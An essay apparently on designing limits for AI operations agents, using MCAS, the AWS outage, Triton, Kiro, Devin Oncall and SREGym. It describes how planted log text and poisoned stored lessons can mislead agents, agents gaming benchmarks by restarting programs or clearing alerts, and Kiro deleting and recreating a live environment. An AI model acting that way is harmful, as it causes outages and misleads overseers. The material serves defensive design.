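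The new MCAS software compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each high reading, moving the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, and cannot act again until the angle has fallen back below the threshold. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control with the column alone. Like a minimum number of servers, this last limit applies to the final state and not just to each step. Doing nothing when the sensors disagree suits MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it, but the same rule would let a fuel tank go on filling.

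### Four limits for an agent with a command line

The two cases support four rules for automatic changes: limit their size, limit their rate, give people a working way to stop them, and require new evidence before repeating one. These rules are easier to write for a load balancer or MCAS, which can take few actions, than for an agent with a command line, which can run any command its account permits. Even a short command may change one server or all of them.

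A size limit therefore has to sit in the system that carries out the change, where software can count what the change would affect, rather than depend on the text of the command. Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes such a rule for Kubernetes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, but gives no measurements of how well it works. Under this rule, Kubernetes itself rejects any request from an agent's account to delete a service or reduce it to zero copies, even if someone steals the agent's credentials and bypasses the usual tools. But an agent could still cut the shop from 100 servers to one. A better rule would reject any change that leaves fewer servers than current traffic needs plus a margin, and would take the traffic figure from a source the agent can't alter. Limits on server counts wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database, so that needs a separate restriction on what the agent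 may do at all.

The shop might limit the rate by letting agents take at most ten servers out of service in any hour. The limit has to count changes instead of commands, because an agent can make a thousand changes with one script. It also has to cover all the agents together, or five agents allowed ten each could remove 50 servers. AWS's cap applies to each load balancer separately, which protects the application behind each one, but a fault that affects many load balancers can still remove a lot of capacity.

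Typing "stop" to an agent is an unreliable way to halt it, because the model may not process the message until its next step, and any script it has started keeps running. A reliable stop removes the agent's permissions, as the shop's test-order check does, and ends its running programs. Engineers also need to be able to reach it during an outage. For about an hour and a half after DynamoDB's address vanished, many customers had trouble signing in to AWS's web console, so a company that kept its agent's off switch there might not have been able to use it.

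Pilots of the 737 MAX could also switch off its automated system, MCAS. On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, the crew faced similar false readings, disabled MCAS with the cut-out switches, and landed safely. The next crew left it on, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Sullenberger, a retired airline captain, told Congress that pilots of earlier 737s could stop the stabiliser by moving the control column, but that Boeing had changed this familiar method on the MAX so that it no longer worked while MCAS was active.

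The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cut-out switches, but this did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* describes both pilots pulling on their columns while they discussed whether they could adjust the stabiliser manually. They later turned the automatic system back on. An agent's off switch should therefore come with instructions for undoing harmful changes already made and a condition for switching the agent back on. AWS's engineers effectively applied such a condition when they waited for new servers to recover before restoring automatic failover.

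People also have to know when to use the switch. AWS's engineers used it 2 hours and 44 minutes after the problem was first detected. Nolan recommends having a procedure ready to disable health checks quickly, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) argues that such controls are of little use without engineers experienced enough to recognise an unfamiliar failure.

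The rule against repetition addresses a common mistake in repairs, in which an agent restarts a server, the alert stays on, and the agent restarts it again. Under the MCAS version of the rule, memory use would have to return to normal and rise again before a second restart. If it never returned to normal, the restart did not work and the agent should call an engineer. Podala Narasimha proposes a similar cut-off when a change fails to improve the measurement that prompted it. The software that enforces this should count commands with the same effect as repeats, because restarting a program, killing it and rebooting the whole machine all interrupt the same service.

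The AWS outage shows a weakness in this rule. Health checks that alternate between failing and passing would look like a series of new events, each permitting another action. The remedy is much the same as for a chattering alarm, which is to count a recovery only after the check has kept passing for several minutes. A limit on the total number of actions would also help.

Retries can also cause errors. If an agent asks for ten more servers, receives no answer and asks again, the shop could end up with 20 more. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) lists repeated external actions and stale information among the ways in which agents can fail. The agent should check the current number of servers before it asks again, and each request should have a unique label so that the platform carries it out only once. AWS's slow Enactor retried for so long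 that its original check was no longer valid. A fresh check as part of each update would have stopped it from applying the old list.

### The price of a slower response

All these limits delay some correct actions. In the shop with 25 broken servers, a cap of 10 makes 17 per cent of requests fail until someone responds. If that takes 20 minutes, about 1.4 million requests fail. Without a cap, a false report about 60 servers would make about 3.6 million requests fail in the same time. If these were the only two kinds of incident and both lasted equally long, the cap would prevent more failures than it caused once there were at least two false reports for every five true ones. A company with very reliable checks might therefore choose a higher cap.

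Cai, Yu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026). They caused five kinds of fault in a test application and had a language model propose repairs. Their software simulated each repair on a simplified copy of the system, which took about eight seconds, and then decided whether to carry it out or ask a person. Raising the confidence required for automatic action from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12 per cent to under 2 per cent. But it also cut the rate of recovery within five minutes from 94 to 65 per cent, and raised the share of actions sent to a person from 5 to 80 per cent.

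Moderate limits, with thresholds between 0.55 and 0.70, had much smaller drawbacks. Harm stayed below 4 per cent and recovery between 82 and 90 per cent. But people had to review between 28 and 50 per cent of the actions, which could become a burden during a large incident. The test used one application and five fault types, so a company would have to measure its own figures.

The formula behind the threshold also shows how a safety check can fail to limit size:

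confidence = 1 − (B ÷ B<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − r)

B is the estimated disruption from a repair, B<sub>max</sub> is the largest estimate among the repairs considered in that incident, and r is how easily engineers can reverse that type of repair, from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set r at 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration. Since B can't exceed B<sub>max</sub>, such a repair always scores at least 0.90 and passes their default threshold of 0.6, however much of the service it would disrupt. A restart has an r of 0.10, so it passes only if its estimated disruption is less than about 44 per cent of the largest estimate. The formula measures disruption only relative to the other repairs, so the system still needs an absolute cap on disruption.

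Surfing Complexity adds that automation that prevents common failures makes a system harder to understand and can introduce rarer, more severe failures. AWS's new cap is itself more automation, which is a good reason to keep limits simple. A fixed minimum number of servers is easy to understand and test, while a rule that adjusts the minimum to traffic handles more situations but depends on another measurement that could be wrong.

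The four rules also differ in how well they withstand an attacker who can write to the telemetry. A size limit, a rate limit and an off switch can work whatever the agent has read, as long as the agent doesn't control them. The rule about new evidence is weaker, because the attacker may be able to supply the evidence. The attacker could also use up the agent's hourly allowance by making ten healthy servers look broken, so that the agent can't disconnect an eleventh that the attacker controls. The company could keep a separate allowance for disconnecting servers after a suspected break-in, but those disconnections should still leave the minimum number of servers in service.

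## Amazon's Kiro triage agent and the limits on what it may do

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding tool, and the team that runs its servers uses an agent to triage alarms. In August 2026 Somarouthu, a developer on that team, described how the agent works and which actions the team reserves for people. The servers pass users' requests to a range of AI models, and each model has its own alarms for availability, delays and other measures. A drop in availability might mean a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly set alarm. The evidence for each cause is in different logs and a different account.

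When an alarm fires, the monitoring software opens a ticket, which is a shared record of the incident. A program called the dispatcher watches the ticket queue and starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The agent investigates and posts its evidence on the ticket, and an on-call engineer decides what to do.

### Thirteen minutes on a Sunday night

At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, an alarm went off for a model's answers stalling partway through. In 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent gathered context, measured the problem, classified it, ruled out other explanations and posted its findings. It reported that the fault was affecting customers and came from either a bug in the live service or capacity scaling. It linked each claim to the query that produced it.

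The engineer then had to choose between fixing the bug and escalating the problem, and could answer in one sentence. The agent had not fully identified the cause, but it had narrowed the search to two possibilities before a person would have started looking. The links also gave the engineer something to check besides the agent's summary, although the agent had chosen which queries to run.

A week earlier, another alarm had seemed to show a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5 per cent came from just two isolated groups of servers. It suspected uneven quotas, and checking them exposed a hidden bug in software the service depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done this, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

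The agent has 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. It starts with only an index and opens the playbook that matches the ticket, because loading all of them would fill its context with instructions for alarms that hadn't fired. For ambiguous judgements, it consults models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. Somarouthu thinks that telling the agent to test and rule out competing explanations before it states a conclusion helped more than any model upgrade.

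In a typical month the agent completes about 250 investigations, or roughly eight a day, with a median time of 13.6 minutes.

### What the agent can change

Reads make up 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls. The rest do something else, such as posting a comment. Their small share is a poor measure of risk, because a single call can delete a database. The risk depends more on what those calls are able to do.

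Every unattended session has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts by default. A list of permitted roles enforces this, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Each session also gets its own credentials, which cover only the task the agent has declared, so someone who stole them could read little beyond what that investigation needed.

The agent declares its own task, so it might mistakenly request more read access than it needs. It still could not change anything in those accounts, because the list of roles doesn't depend on what the agent declares.

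The team's rule that only humans may resolve a ticket or change its severity is written in the agent's steering file, a text of instructions that the model reads. Unlike the read-only limit, which holds whatever text the model produces, this rule depends on the model following it. Closing a ticket by mistake has much the same effect as silencing an alarm, since people stop looking. It would be safer if the ticket system refused to let the agent's account make either change.

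The same file lets the agent draft code changes without asking first, because a person reviews every draft. Somarouthu concludes that no single autonomy setting works and that each action needs its own rule.

Read-only access also doesn't stop an agent from publishing what it has read. Early versions of the agent posted every step of their work in threads that customers could see. The content was accurate, so it only cluttered the threads, but posts like these could expose private data from logs. The agent now posts one short message in the thread and puts the details in a work log.

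Parallel sessions could also cause an alarm flood by sending another team duplicate reports. A shared record prevents this by letting only one agent file a ticket with the team responsible for the faulty component, even if ten are investigating the same incident.

### Ticket comments saved as lessons

When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. At one point, the program that saved these corrections accepted whatever text was waiting when a session ended. When a session was interrupted, the program therefore saved raw ticket comments, and the agent treated them as operating advice in later sessions. The team now checks the format of each correction before saving it and prunes the collection every night.

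Suppose an engineer writes "ignore this alarm, we're running a test" on a ticket. The advice is sound for an hour, but it would be dangerous as a permanent rule. A format check would probably reject the raw comment, but it would accept the same advice if it were correctly formatted. With eight investigations a day, a bad lesson could reach about eight sessions before the next pruning, and many more if the pruning missed it.

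Stored lessons are also a source of common cause failure, because every session reads them. If ten agents agree, they might all be repeating one bad lesson. The team had a similar problem when one outdated line in its documentation spread into several tickets before a person noticed.

Plants require a review and tests before anyone changes safety logic. A stored lesson can change how the agent responds to every later alarm, so a person should approve each lesson, particularly because ticket comments may quote text from outsiders. Engineers already review the playbooks that the agent drafts.

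### Devin Oncall, which makes some repairs itself

Cognition gives its agent more authority. In May 2026, Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* described an agent that could investigate a report, post a summary, tag the right person or propose a code change. By October its successor, Devin Oncall, was also making repairs. Rachleff and colleagues report that at one customer, Reducto, it often fixes medium-severity faults itself, or writes and tests a code change before it pages an engineer. It once detected worrying trends across several alerts there and opened an incident well before the main production alerts fired.

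Other customers use it more cautiously. At RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, it collects the logs for vehicles named in customer reports, and engineers review its analysis.

Cognition lets administrators set each of the agent's tools to "Allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". Each setting applies to a whole tool, so the platform still needs its own limit on the size of a change. Cognition also shows whether the agent investigated, forwarded, grouped or skipped each event behind an alert. Engineers need the record of skipped events for the same reason plants keep records of shelved alarms.

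Rachleff and colleagues report that agents working on live systems still tend to stop at the first plausible cause. Devin Oncall therefore has a second agent that reviews the first agent's recent reasoning, tool calls and results. It looks for mistakes such as dismissing telemetry that contradicts the diagnosis or treating correlation as causation, which is the weakness Palcuie sees in Anthropic's model.

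For example, if memory use rises soon after a release, the main agent may blame the release. A good reviewer would ask whether memory use also rose on servers still running the old version. Such questions can catch bad reasoning, but a reviewer that reads the same data as the main agent is not an independent layer. The reviewer also runs in parallel with the main agent, which doesn't wait for it, so an objection could arrive after a repair has started. The main agent should have to wait for the review before starting any repair that engineers can't easily reverse.

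### When to wake the engineer

Reducto's technical chief says its engineers mostly no longer get paged. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents well but worries about the ones they can't. In his scenario, an agent's failed repairs make a difficult fault worse before people join in. Those people then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, possibly while the agent is still making changes.

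Some of this danger depends on when the software pages the engineer. Suppose a fault causes serious harm after 30 minutes, and an engineer needs 10 minutes to get to a computer and 12 to make the repair. That leaves the agent 8 minutes to work alone, but a typical Kiro investigation takes 13.6. For faults with such a short process safety time, the software should page the engineer as soon as the alarm fires. The agent can then investigate while the engineer gets to a computer.

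### How SREGym tests an agent

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 problems in which agents must repair running software. The software includes a test version of a social network and a hotel booking service, with simulated customers. For each problem, the benchmark introduces one or more faults, such as a wrong network port or a disk that returns errors. The agent can search the metrics, logs and traces and run commands that change the system. It submits a diagnosis first, then reports when it has finished the repair.

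A language model grades the diagnosis by comparing it with the known cause. It answers nine yes-or-no questions in three groups: whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and judged its extent. To pass, the average of the three group scores must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. An agent that gets one group entirely wrong can score at most 2/3, so it can't pass. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, this grader agreed with a human expert on 95.

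To assess the repair, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, for instance by measuring how many customer requests succeed. It doesn't rely on alerts, because an agent can clear them without repairing anything. In an older benchmark, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems just by repeatedly restarting programs.

SREGym can also add noise, small disturbances that go away by themselves, such as a brief network delay. In the noisy tests, two kinds of disturbance occurred every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. The SREGym paper, which appeared in May 2026 and has since been revised, reports results for two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a specialised repair agent called Stratus. Each cell gives the figure without noise first, then the figure with noise.

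| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse, by about 10 percentage points for the three strongest combinations. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

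Repairs mostly held up better, partly because an agent can see that the problem persists and try something else. After a wrong diagnosis, 22 to 62 per cent of repairs still succeeded. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts matter little on a test system, but on a live system each one is another change that could do harm. Requiring new evidence before a repeated repair would probably lower an agent's score on this benchmark but make it safer to use.

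Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks did not include. On those, the three strongest combinations got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 15 to 28 per cent of runs without noise, compared with about 60 per cent on problems from the older benchmarks. When a disk returned errors, the agents blamed the application, and none suggested checking the disk.

Another of these failures was a retry storm. The hotel service timed out internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retried each one up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors made requests time out, and the retries then kept the service overloaded after the strain had ended. Agents found the aggressive retry settings, but none also identified the resource limit that interacted with those settings.

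On these 13 problems, Claude Code got both parts right in 19 of 39 runs with noise and 11 without it. There is no obvious reason why noise would help, so this may be chance.

### Perfect scores on the short version

Agents have improved a great deal since then. Rachleff and colleagues list the best score of each new model between July and October 2026 on SREGym-Lite, a short version with 17 faults. The score is how often the model got both parts right. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 45.1 per cent, Claude Opus 5 reached 76.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 100 per cent. A rival agent, CloudThinker, also scored 100 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

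The short version is therefore too easy for the best agents, and it is too small for a perfect score to establish high reliability. An agent that fixed 84 per cent of similar faults would have about a 5 per cent chance of fixing all 17, so a perfect score can't confidently rule out a failure rate of about one in six.

The benchmark also doesn't include an attacker. Its noise is random and goes away without help, and it isn't designed to suggest a particular wrong repair. An attacker who knew that agents seize on the first plausible anomaly could plant one, along with a log message recommending a harmful command. The final check mainly tests the system's health, so an agent could fix the network port, copy the customer records to a stranger and still pass.

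SREGym therefore measures skill, but a company deciding how much authority to give an agent also needs to know what the agent does when someone misleads it. The company could test this by adding misleading messages to the same 90 problems and counting every forbidden action, including those in runs where the repair succeeds.

### The December 2025 outage

An earlier outage at Amazon involved Kiro, the coding tool the triage agent runs on. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers allowed Kiro to change a live system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that nobody had required the usual approval from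 a second person.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. The Decoder reports that the affected region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

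The two accounts also differ over an earlier incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had contributed to a previous outage. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

They agree, however, that the permissions were too broad. Amazon describes this as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but an agent's permissions determine how much damage a bad decision can do. Deleting and rebuilding is often a reasonable repair on a test system that nobody depends on, but on a live service it causes an outage until the rebuild is finished.

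By default, Kiro asks the engineer using it for authorisation before it acts. In this case that engineer's account had the excessive permissions, so the request was not an independent check. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This adds a second person, but a block on deletion in the platform itself would not depend on how carefully that person reads the request.

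### Which permissions match plant practice

Most of these limits have a close relative in a plant:

| Limit on the agent | Nearest plant rule | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access by default | The control system may read safety sensors but can write very little to the safety system | Well |
| Only people change a ticket's severity | A change to an alarm's priority needs formal approval | Well, if the ticket system enforces it |
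| A second person approves access to live systems | Someone must authorise every bypass | Well |
| Credentials for one session | A bypass must be as short as possible | Partly |
| A second agent reviews the reasoning | None | New |
| Stored lessons change later sessions | Changes to safety logic need review and testing | Badly, unless a person approves each lesson |

Limiting credentials to a single session is stricter than plant practice. An operator's authority comes with the job and stays much the same from one alarm to the next, because changing it for each alarm would be impractical. Software can issue new permissions for each of 250 investigations a month, so an agent that makes a mistake in one session can't use permissions meant for another. This is a clear improvement on letting an agent inherit all the permissions of an engineer's account.

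Changes to alarm limits also need human approval, though the Kiro agent may draft them. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company has its model study a new service's data and alerts for the first few days, then suggest extra rules and adjustments to rules that are too broad or too narrow. A few days of data can show how much a reading normally varies, but they may contain no serious failure, and they don't show how long an engineer needs to respond. The reviewer should ask for a consequence and a response time before accepting a new limit, just as a rationalisation team would.

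A read-only agent can't repair anything, however. At 2:46 that Sunday morning, the model's answers were still stalling, and customers had to wait for the on-call engineer. If the engineer took another 15 minutes to respond, more than half of the delay would be spent waiting for them. The team could shorten the delay by letting the agent make one small, reversible repair for a particular alarm, such as adding a fixed number of servers, and keeping its access read-only for everything else.

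## The 2017 Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders took over the safety controllers that ran automatic shutdowns at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Unlike the accidents at Milford Haven and Buncefield, this was deliberate. The malware became known as Triton, after the Triconex controllers it attacked, which the French company Schneider Electric makes.

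### A key left in the wrong position

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. The head of the security company Dragos dates their arrival to as early as 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). A buffer network was supposed to separate the office computers from the plant's controls. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the plant "on paper had a secure architecture", but the buffer's firewall was badly configured too. The intruders crossed the buffer and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

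Each controller has a physical key switch. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis that uses another name for Triton, explains that nobody can reprogram a controller until its key is turned from "run" to "program". E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program". Idaho National Laboratory's timeline implies that the intruders set the key themselves, which seems unlikely because they were working remotely.

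The controllers raised alarms that they were in program mode. Operators saw them but took no action, because the plant's procedures required only one acknowledgement a day. These messages were not alarms by ISA's definition, since they did not require a timely response. A rationalisation team could have required operators to find out who was reprogramming the controller and, if nobody was, to turn its key back out of program mode.

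### Two shutdowns

One Saturday evening in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. The plant restarted about a week later. Gutmanis says Schneider wrongly blamed a mechanical failure and should have investigated the plant more widely. Schneider replies that the plant had removed the controller's processors and sent them to the company's laboratory in California. It says cutting the power had already erased their memory. The laboratory found nothing wrong with the processors and sent them back.

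In both accounts, engineers were looking for a broken part. When they found none, they should have considered a random fault less likely and a design error or deliberate interference more likely. Staff restarted the plant without knowing the real cause, and the intruders remained in its systems for another two months.

On 4 August the safety controllers shut the plant down again. Staff in the control room had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The investigators, quoted in ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*, found that a comparison of program code between redundant processors had failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) blames bugs in the malware. This time the company suspected an attack, and security specialists found Triton on six controllers,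 including one that managed burners. The plant stayed shut for ten days.

Redundancy helped only because the attackers made a mistake. If they had put identical, working code on every processor, the comparison between them would probably have passed. It also helped that these controllers are designed to stop the plant when their own checks fail, instead of carrying on with a warning.

The June shutdown might also have exposed the attack if someone had copied the controller's memory before cutting the power. Similarly, when an agent behaves strangely, engineers should save its instructions, its tool calls and the text it has read before they restart it, since a clean restart may remove both the problem and the evidence.

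ICS-CERT points out that disabling a safety system does not cause an accident by itself, because the safety system doesn't run the process. Serious harm requires the process to go wrong at the same time. But the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system, according to E&E News, so they might have been able to cause both failures. Gutmanis said the worst outcome would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

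The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and others designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal. The indictment does not prove this, though the FBI also attributes the malware to that institute.

Stuxnet, an earlier attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, had already shown how a plant can appear normal while someone damages it. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet's aim as reprogramming industrial controllers and hiding the changes from operators. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) traces an early version, which could close valves in the plant, back to at least November 2007. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the malware recorded 21 seconds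 of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The operators' screens and the alarm software both received these normal readings. A mass balance would have exposed the closed valve at Milford Haven, but it could have missed this attack, because readings recorded together during normal running still add up.

### What an intruder does to the arithmetic

Under two-out-of-three voting, three gauges that each miss a high level 1 time in 100 fail together about 3 times in 10,000, provided their faults are independent. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that an intruder controls all three gauges when the plant needs them:

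three gauges: 0.0003 + 0.001 = 0.0013

five gauges, any three of which can trigger the shutdown: 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101

Two more gauges make random failure about 30 times less likely, but the total falls by less than a quarter.

So far an intruder resembles any other common cause failure, but an intruder can also choose when to cause harm. Gauges that fail by accident do no harm until the tank happens to overfill, and technicians may find the fault before then. Someone who controls both the gauges and the inlet valve can falsify the readings and then open the valve.

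This can invalidate the calculation for a whole series of protective layers. The petrol tank in the earlier example overflows about once in 1,100 years because its alarm and its shutdown each reduce the frequency tenfold. If an intruder gains control of the valve, the alarm and the shutdown once a century and uses them to cause an overflow, the tank overflows about once in 92 years. The two tenfold reductions don't apply to the intruder's overflows because the intruder has defeated both layers.

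The "once a century" figure is also far less reliable than the others. A manufacturer can count failures across thousands of sensors, and a corroded wire doesn't adapt to repairs, but the intruders at Petro Rabigh changed their methods as the company responded. When the company changed passwords and began to send login codes by text message, the intruders altered the phone numbers on some accounts to receive the codes themselves. After the August shutdown, according to the FBI, they broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

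Proof tests are also less useful against an attacker. A jammed switch is still jammed when a technician tests it, but malware can let a controller pass every test and interfere later. Testing monthly instead of yearly therefore reduces the risk from random faults but may not reduce the risk from malware. Triton existed only in the controller's working memory, so a restart would have removed it, but the intruders could have reinstalled it as long as they had access to the workstation and the key stayed in "program".

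### Three gauges on one tank

Suppose a tank holds 8 metres of petrol and has three accurate gauges. The control system uses the median, the middle of the three readings, and raises an alarm if any two differ by more than half a metre. An attacker wants the tank to look emptier than it is:

| Gauges altered to 5 metres | Readings | Median | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |
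| One | 5, 8, 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Two | 5, 5, 8 | 5 | 3 |
| All three | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the attacker alters one of the three gauges, the control system does not use the false level, and the alarm alerts technicians. If the attacker alters two, the system uses the false level. The alarm still sounds, but technicians may well suspect the one accurate gauge because it disagrees with the others. If the attacker alters all three, the readings agree, and no check that compares them can detect the problem.

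A check against the flow meter might do better, because it would show a fault if all three gauges stayed at exactly 5 metres while petrol flowed in. But if an attacker instead subtracts 3 metres from the true level, the displayed level rises at the right speed and looks odd only at the moment the subtraction starts. Comparing changes in level with flow can't detect a constant error that was already there.

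### The general result for power grids

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general version of this. A grid's control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the rest from many meters. In the simplified model that the proof uses:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at different points. The list z holds the m meter readings, and e holds the small error in each reading. H, a table with m rows and n columns, gives the effect of each unknown on each reading. It depends on how the grid's lines are connected and on their electrical properties.

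The control centre calculates x̂, the estimate of x that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates Hx̂, what the meters should have shown if the estimate were right. The difference, z − Hx̂, is called the residual. If the residual's overall size exceeds a set threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

An attacker adds false amounts to the readings. Call the list of these amounts a, the attack vector. Liu and colleagues showed that the attack goes undetected if the original readings would have passed the check and

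a = Hc

where c is any list of n errors, not all zero, that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimate. The false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the state of the grid had changed by c, so the estimate also shifts by c. The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack doesn't alter the residual, however large the false change. The control centre compares the residual with a threshold, so a stricter threshold doesn't help.

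For the tank, x is the level and H is a column of three ones, since each gauge shows the level directly. The attacker chooses c = −3, so a is −3 for every gauge. Altering only one gauge doesn't fit the formula. With equally weighted gauges, the estimate in that case is the average, 7 metres, and the readings differ from it by −2, 1 and 1 metres, which the check would detect.

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who can alter more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable attack. With three gauges and one level, m − n is 2, so the attacker needs all three gauges. In a power grid, an attacker may need far fewer than m − n meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, altering 10 was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one estimated quantity, because each quantity affects only a few nearby meters. The total number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to how well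 a particular measurement is protected.

These attacks have strong practical limits. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Power companies normally keep this information inside their control centres. The attacker also has to alter meters, many of them in guarded substations, or change their data in transit. The proof uses a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. Experienced operators may also notice that something looks wrong. Liu and colleagues concluded that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids.

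Fewer of these limits apply to a web service. A stranger who sends a request doesn't need to know H, because the service writes matching records of the request. The match between them is good evidence that a request came in, but poor evidence for any explanation the sender wrote in it.

### One gauge that nobody can reach

The same mathematics suggests a defence. If the attacker can't alter one of the tank's three gauges, a must be zero for that gauge. Since every gauge has the same entry in H, c must also be zero, and no undetectable attack exists. More generally, a control centre has to protect at least n meters, because with fewer, the attacker can alter more than m − n. It also has to choose meters that together determine every unknown quantity.

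Ordinary voting can cancel out this advantage. If the protected gauge reads 8 metres and the two altered gauges read 5, two-out-of-three voting accepts the altered readings. The protected gauge must therefore be able to trigger the shutdown alone, although this causes more spurious trips.

For an agent, the equivalent is the online shop's test orders. If they fail, the agent should lose its permissions, no matter how healthy the logs look.

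### Barriers between the intruder and the controller

Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild* lists conditions the attack needed to work. The plant had to use an older controller model with particular firmware, the software built into the device. The attackers had to reach the safety network and a computer connected to it, and the key had to stay in "program" long enough. Removing any one of these conditions would have blocked this version of Triton, but determined attackers might have looked for another way in. The FBI warns that someone could design a similar attack on other makers' safety systems.

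IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones. Data may pass between zones only through defined connections called conduits. After the attack, Schneider advised keeping safety controllers on an isolated network arranged this way and connecting the workstations that program them to no other network.

Zones suit agents well because a company can put the programs that read strangers' text in one zone and the programs that change servers in another, with a narrow connection between them. But Petro Rabigh had a buffer between its networks and still lost control of both sides. A company using zones should regularly try to cross its own boundaries, for example by using the agent's account to request a password it should never get.

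A physical key switch works because no message over the network can turn it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to require a person to touch a small security device before the agent has permission to make changes. Unlike the key at Petro Rabigh, which stayed where someone had left it, this permission can expire after an hour. The FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in "program" mode, and regular checks on who has the keys.

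ICS-CERT found that once Triton was in a controller's memory, the attackers could use it whatever position the key was in. Similarly, if someone misleads an agent while it has permission to make changes, the agent might schedule a script to run the next day. Ending the agent's permission won't stop that script if it runs under another account, so engineers also have to look for anything the agent has left behind.

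The FBI also recommends one-way links for programs that need data from a safety system. The hardware can send data in only one direction, so readings can leave the safety network but no command can enter it. An agent that only diagnoses faults can work from logs copied over such a link, but one that makes repairs needs a way to send commands back, which removes much of the protection.

A one-way link from a service to a diagnostic agent prevents the agent from affecting the service, but text planted in the logs can still reach the agent and mislead it.

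Mechanical devices provide the last barrier because they don't use network data. The pressure in a vessel pushes a relief valve open against a spring, so an intruder can't keep it closed by falsifying the readings in the control room. But engineers size relief valves for the accidents they expect, and an intruder may be able to cause a larger accident or several at once.

This barrier has the weakest counterpart in software. The closest is a backup on a disconnected drive, which no command can delete until someone plugs the drive in. Storage that blocks the deletion of any backup for 30 days is more convenient and also works regardless of what the logs contain, but it depends on software and on whoever can change its settings. Both protect against an agent that destroys data, but neither would stop an agent from publishing customer records or switching off a working server.

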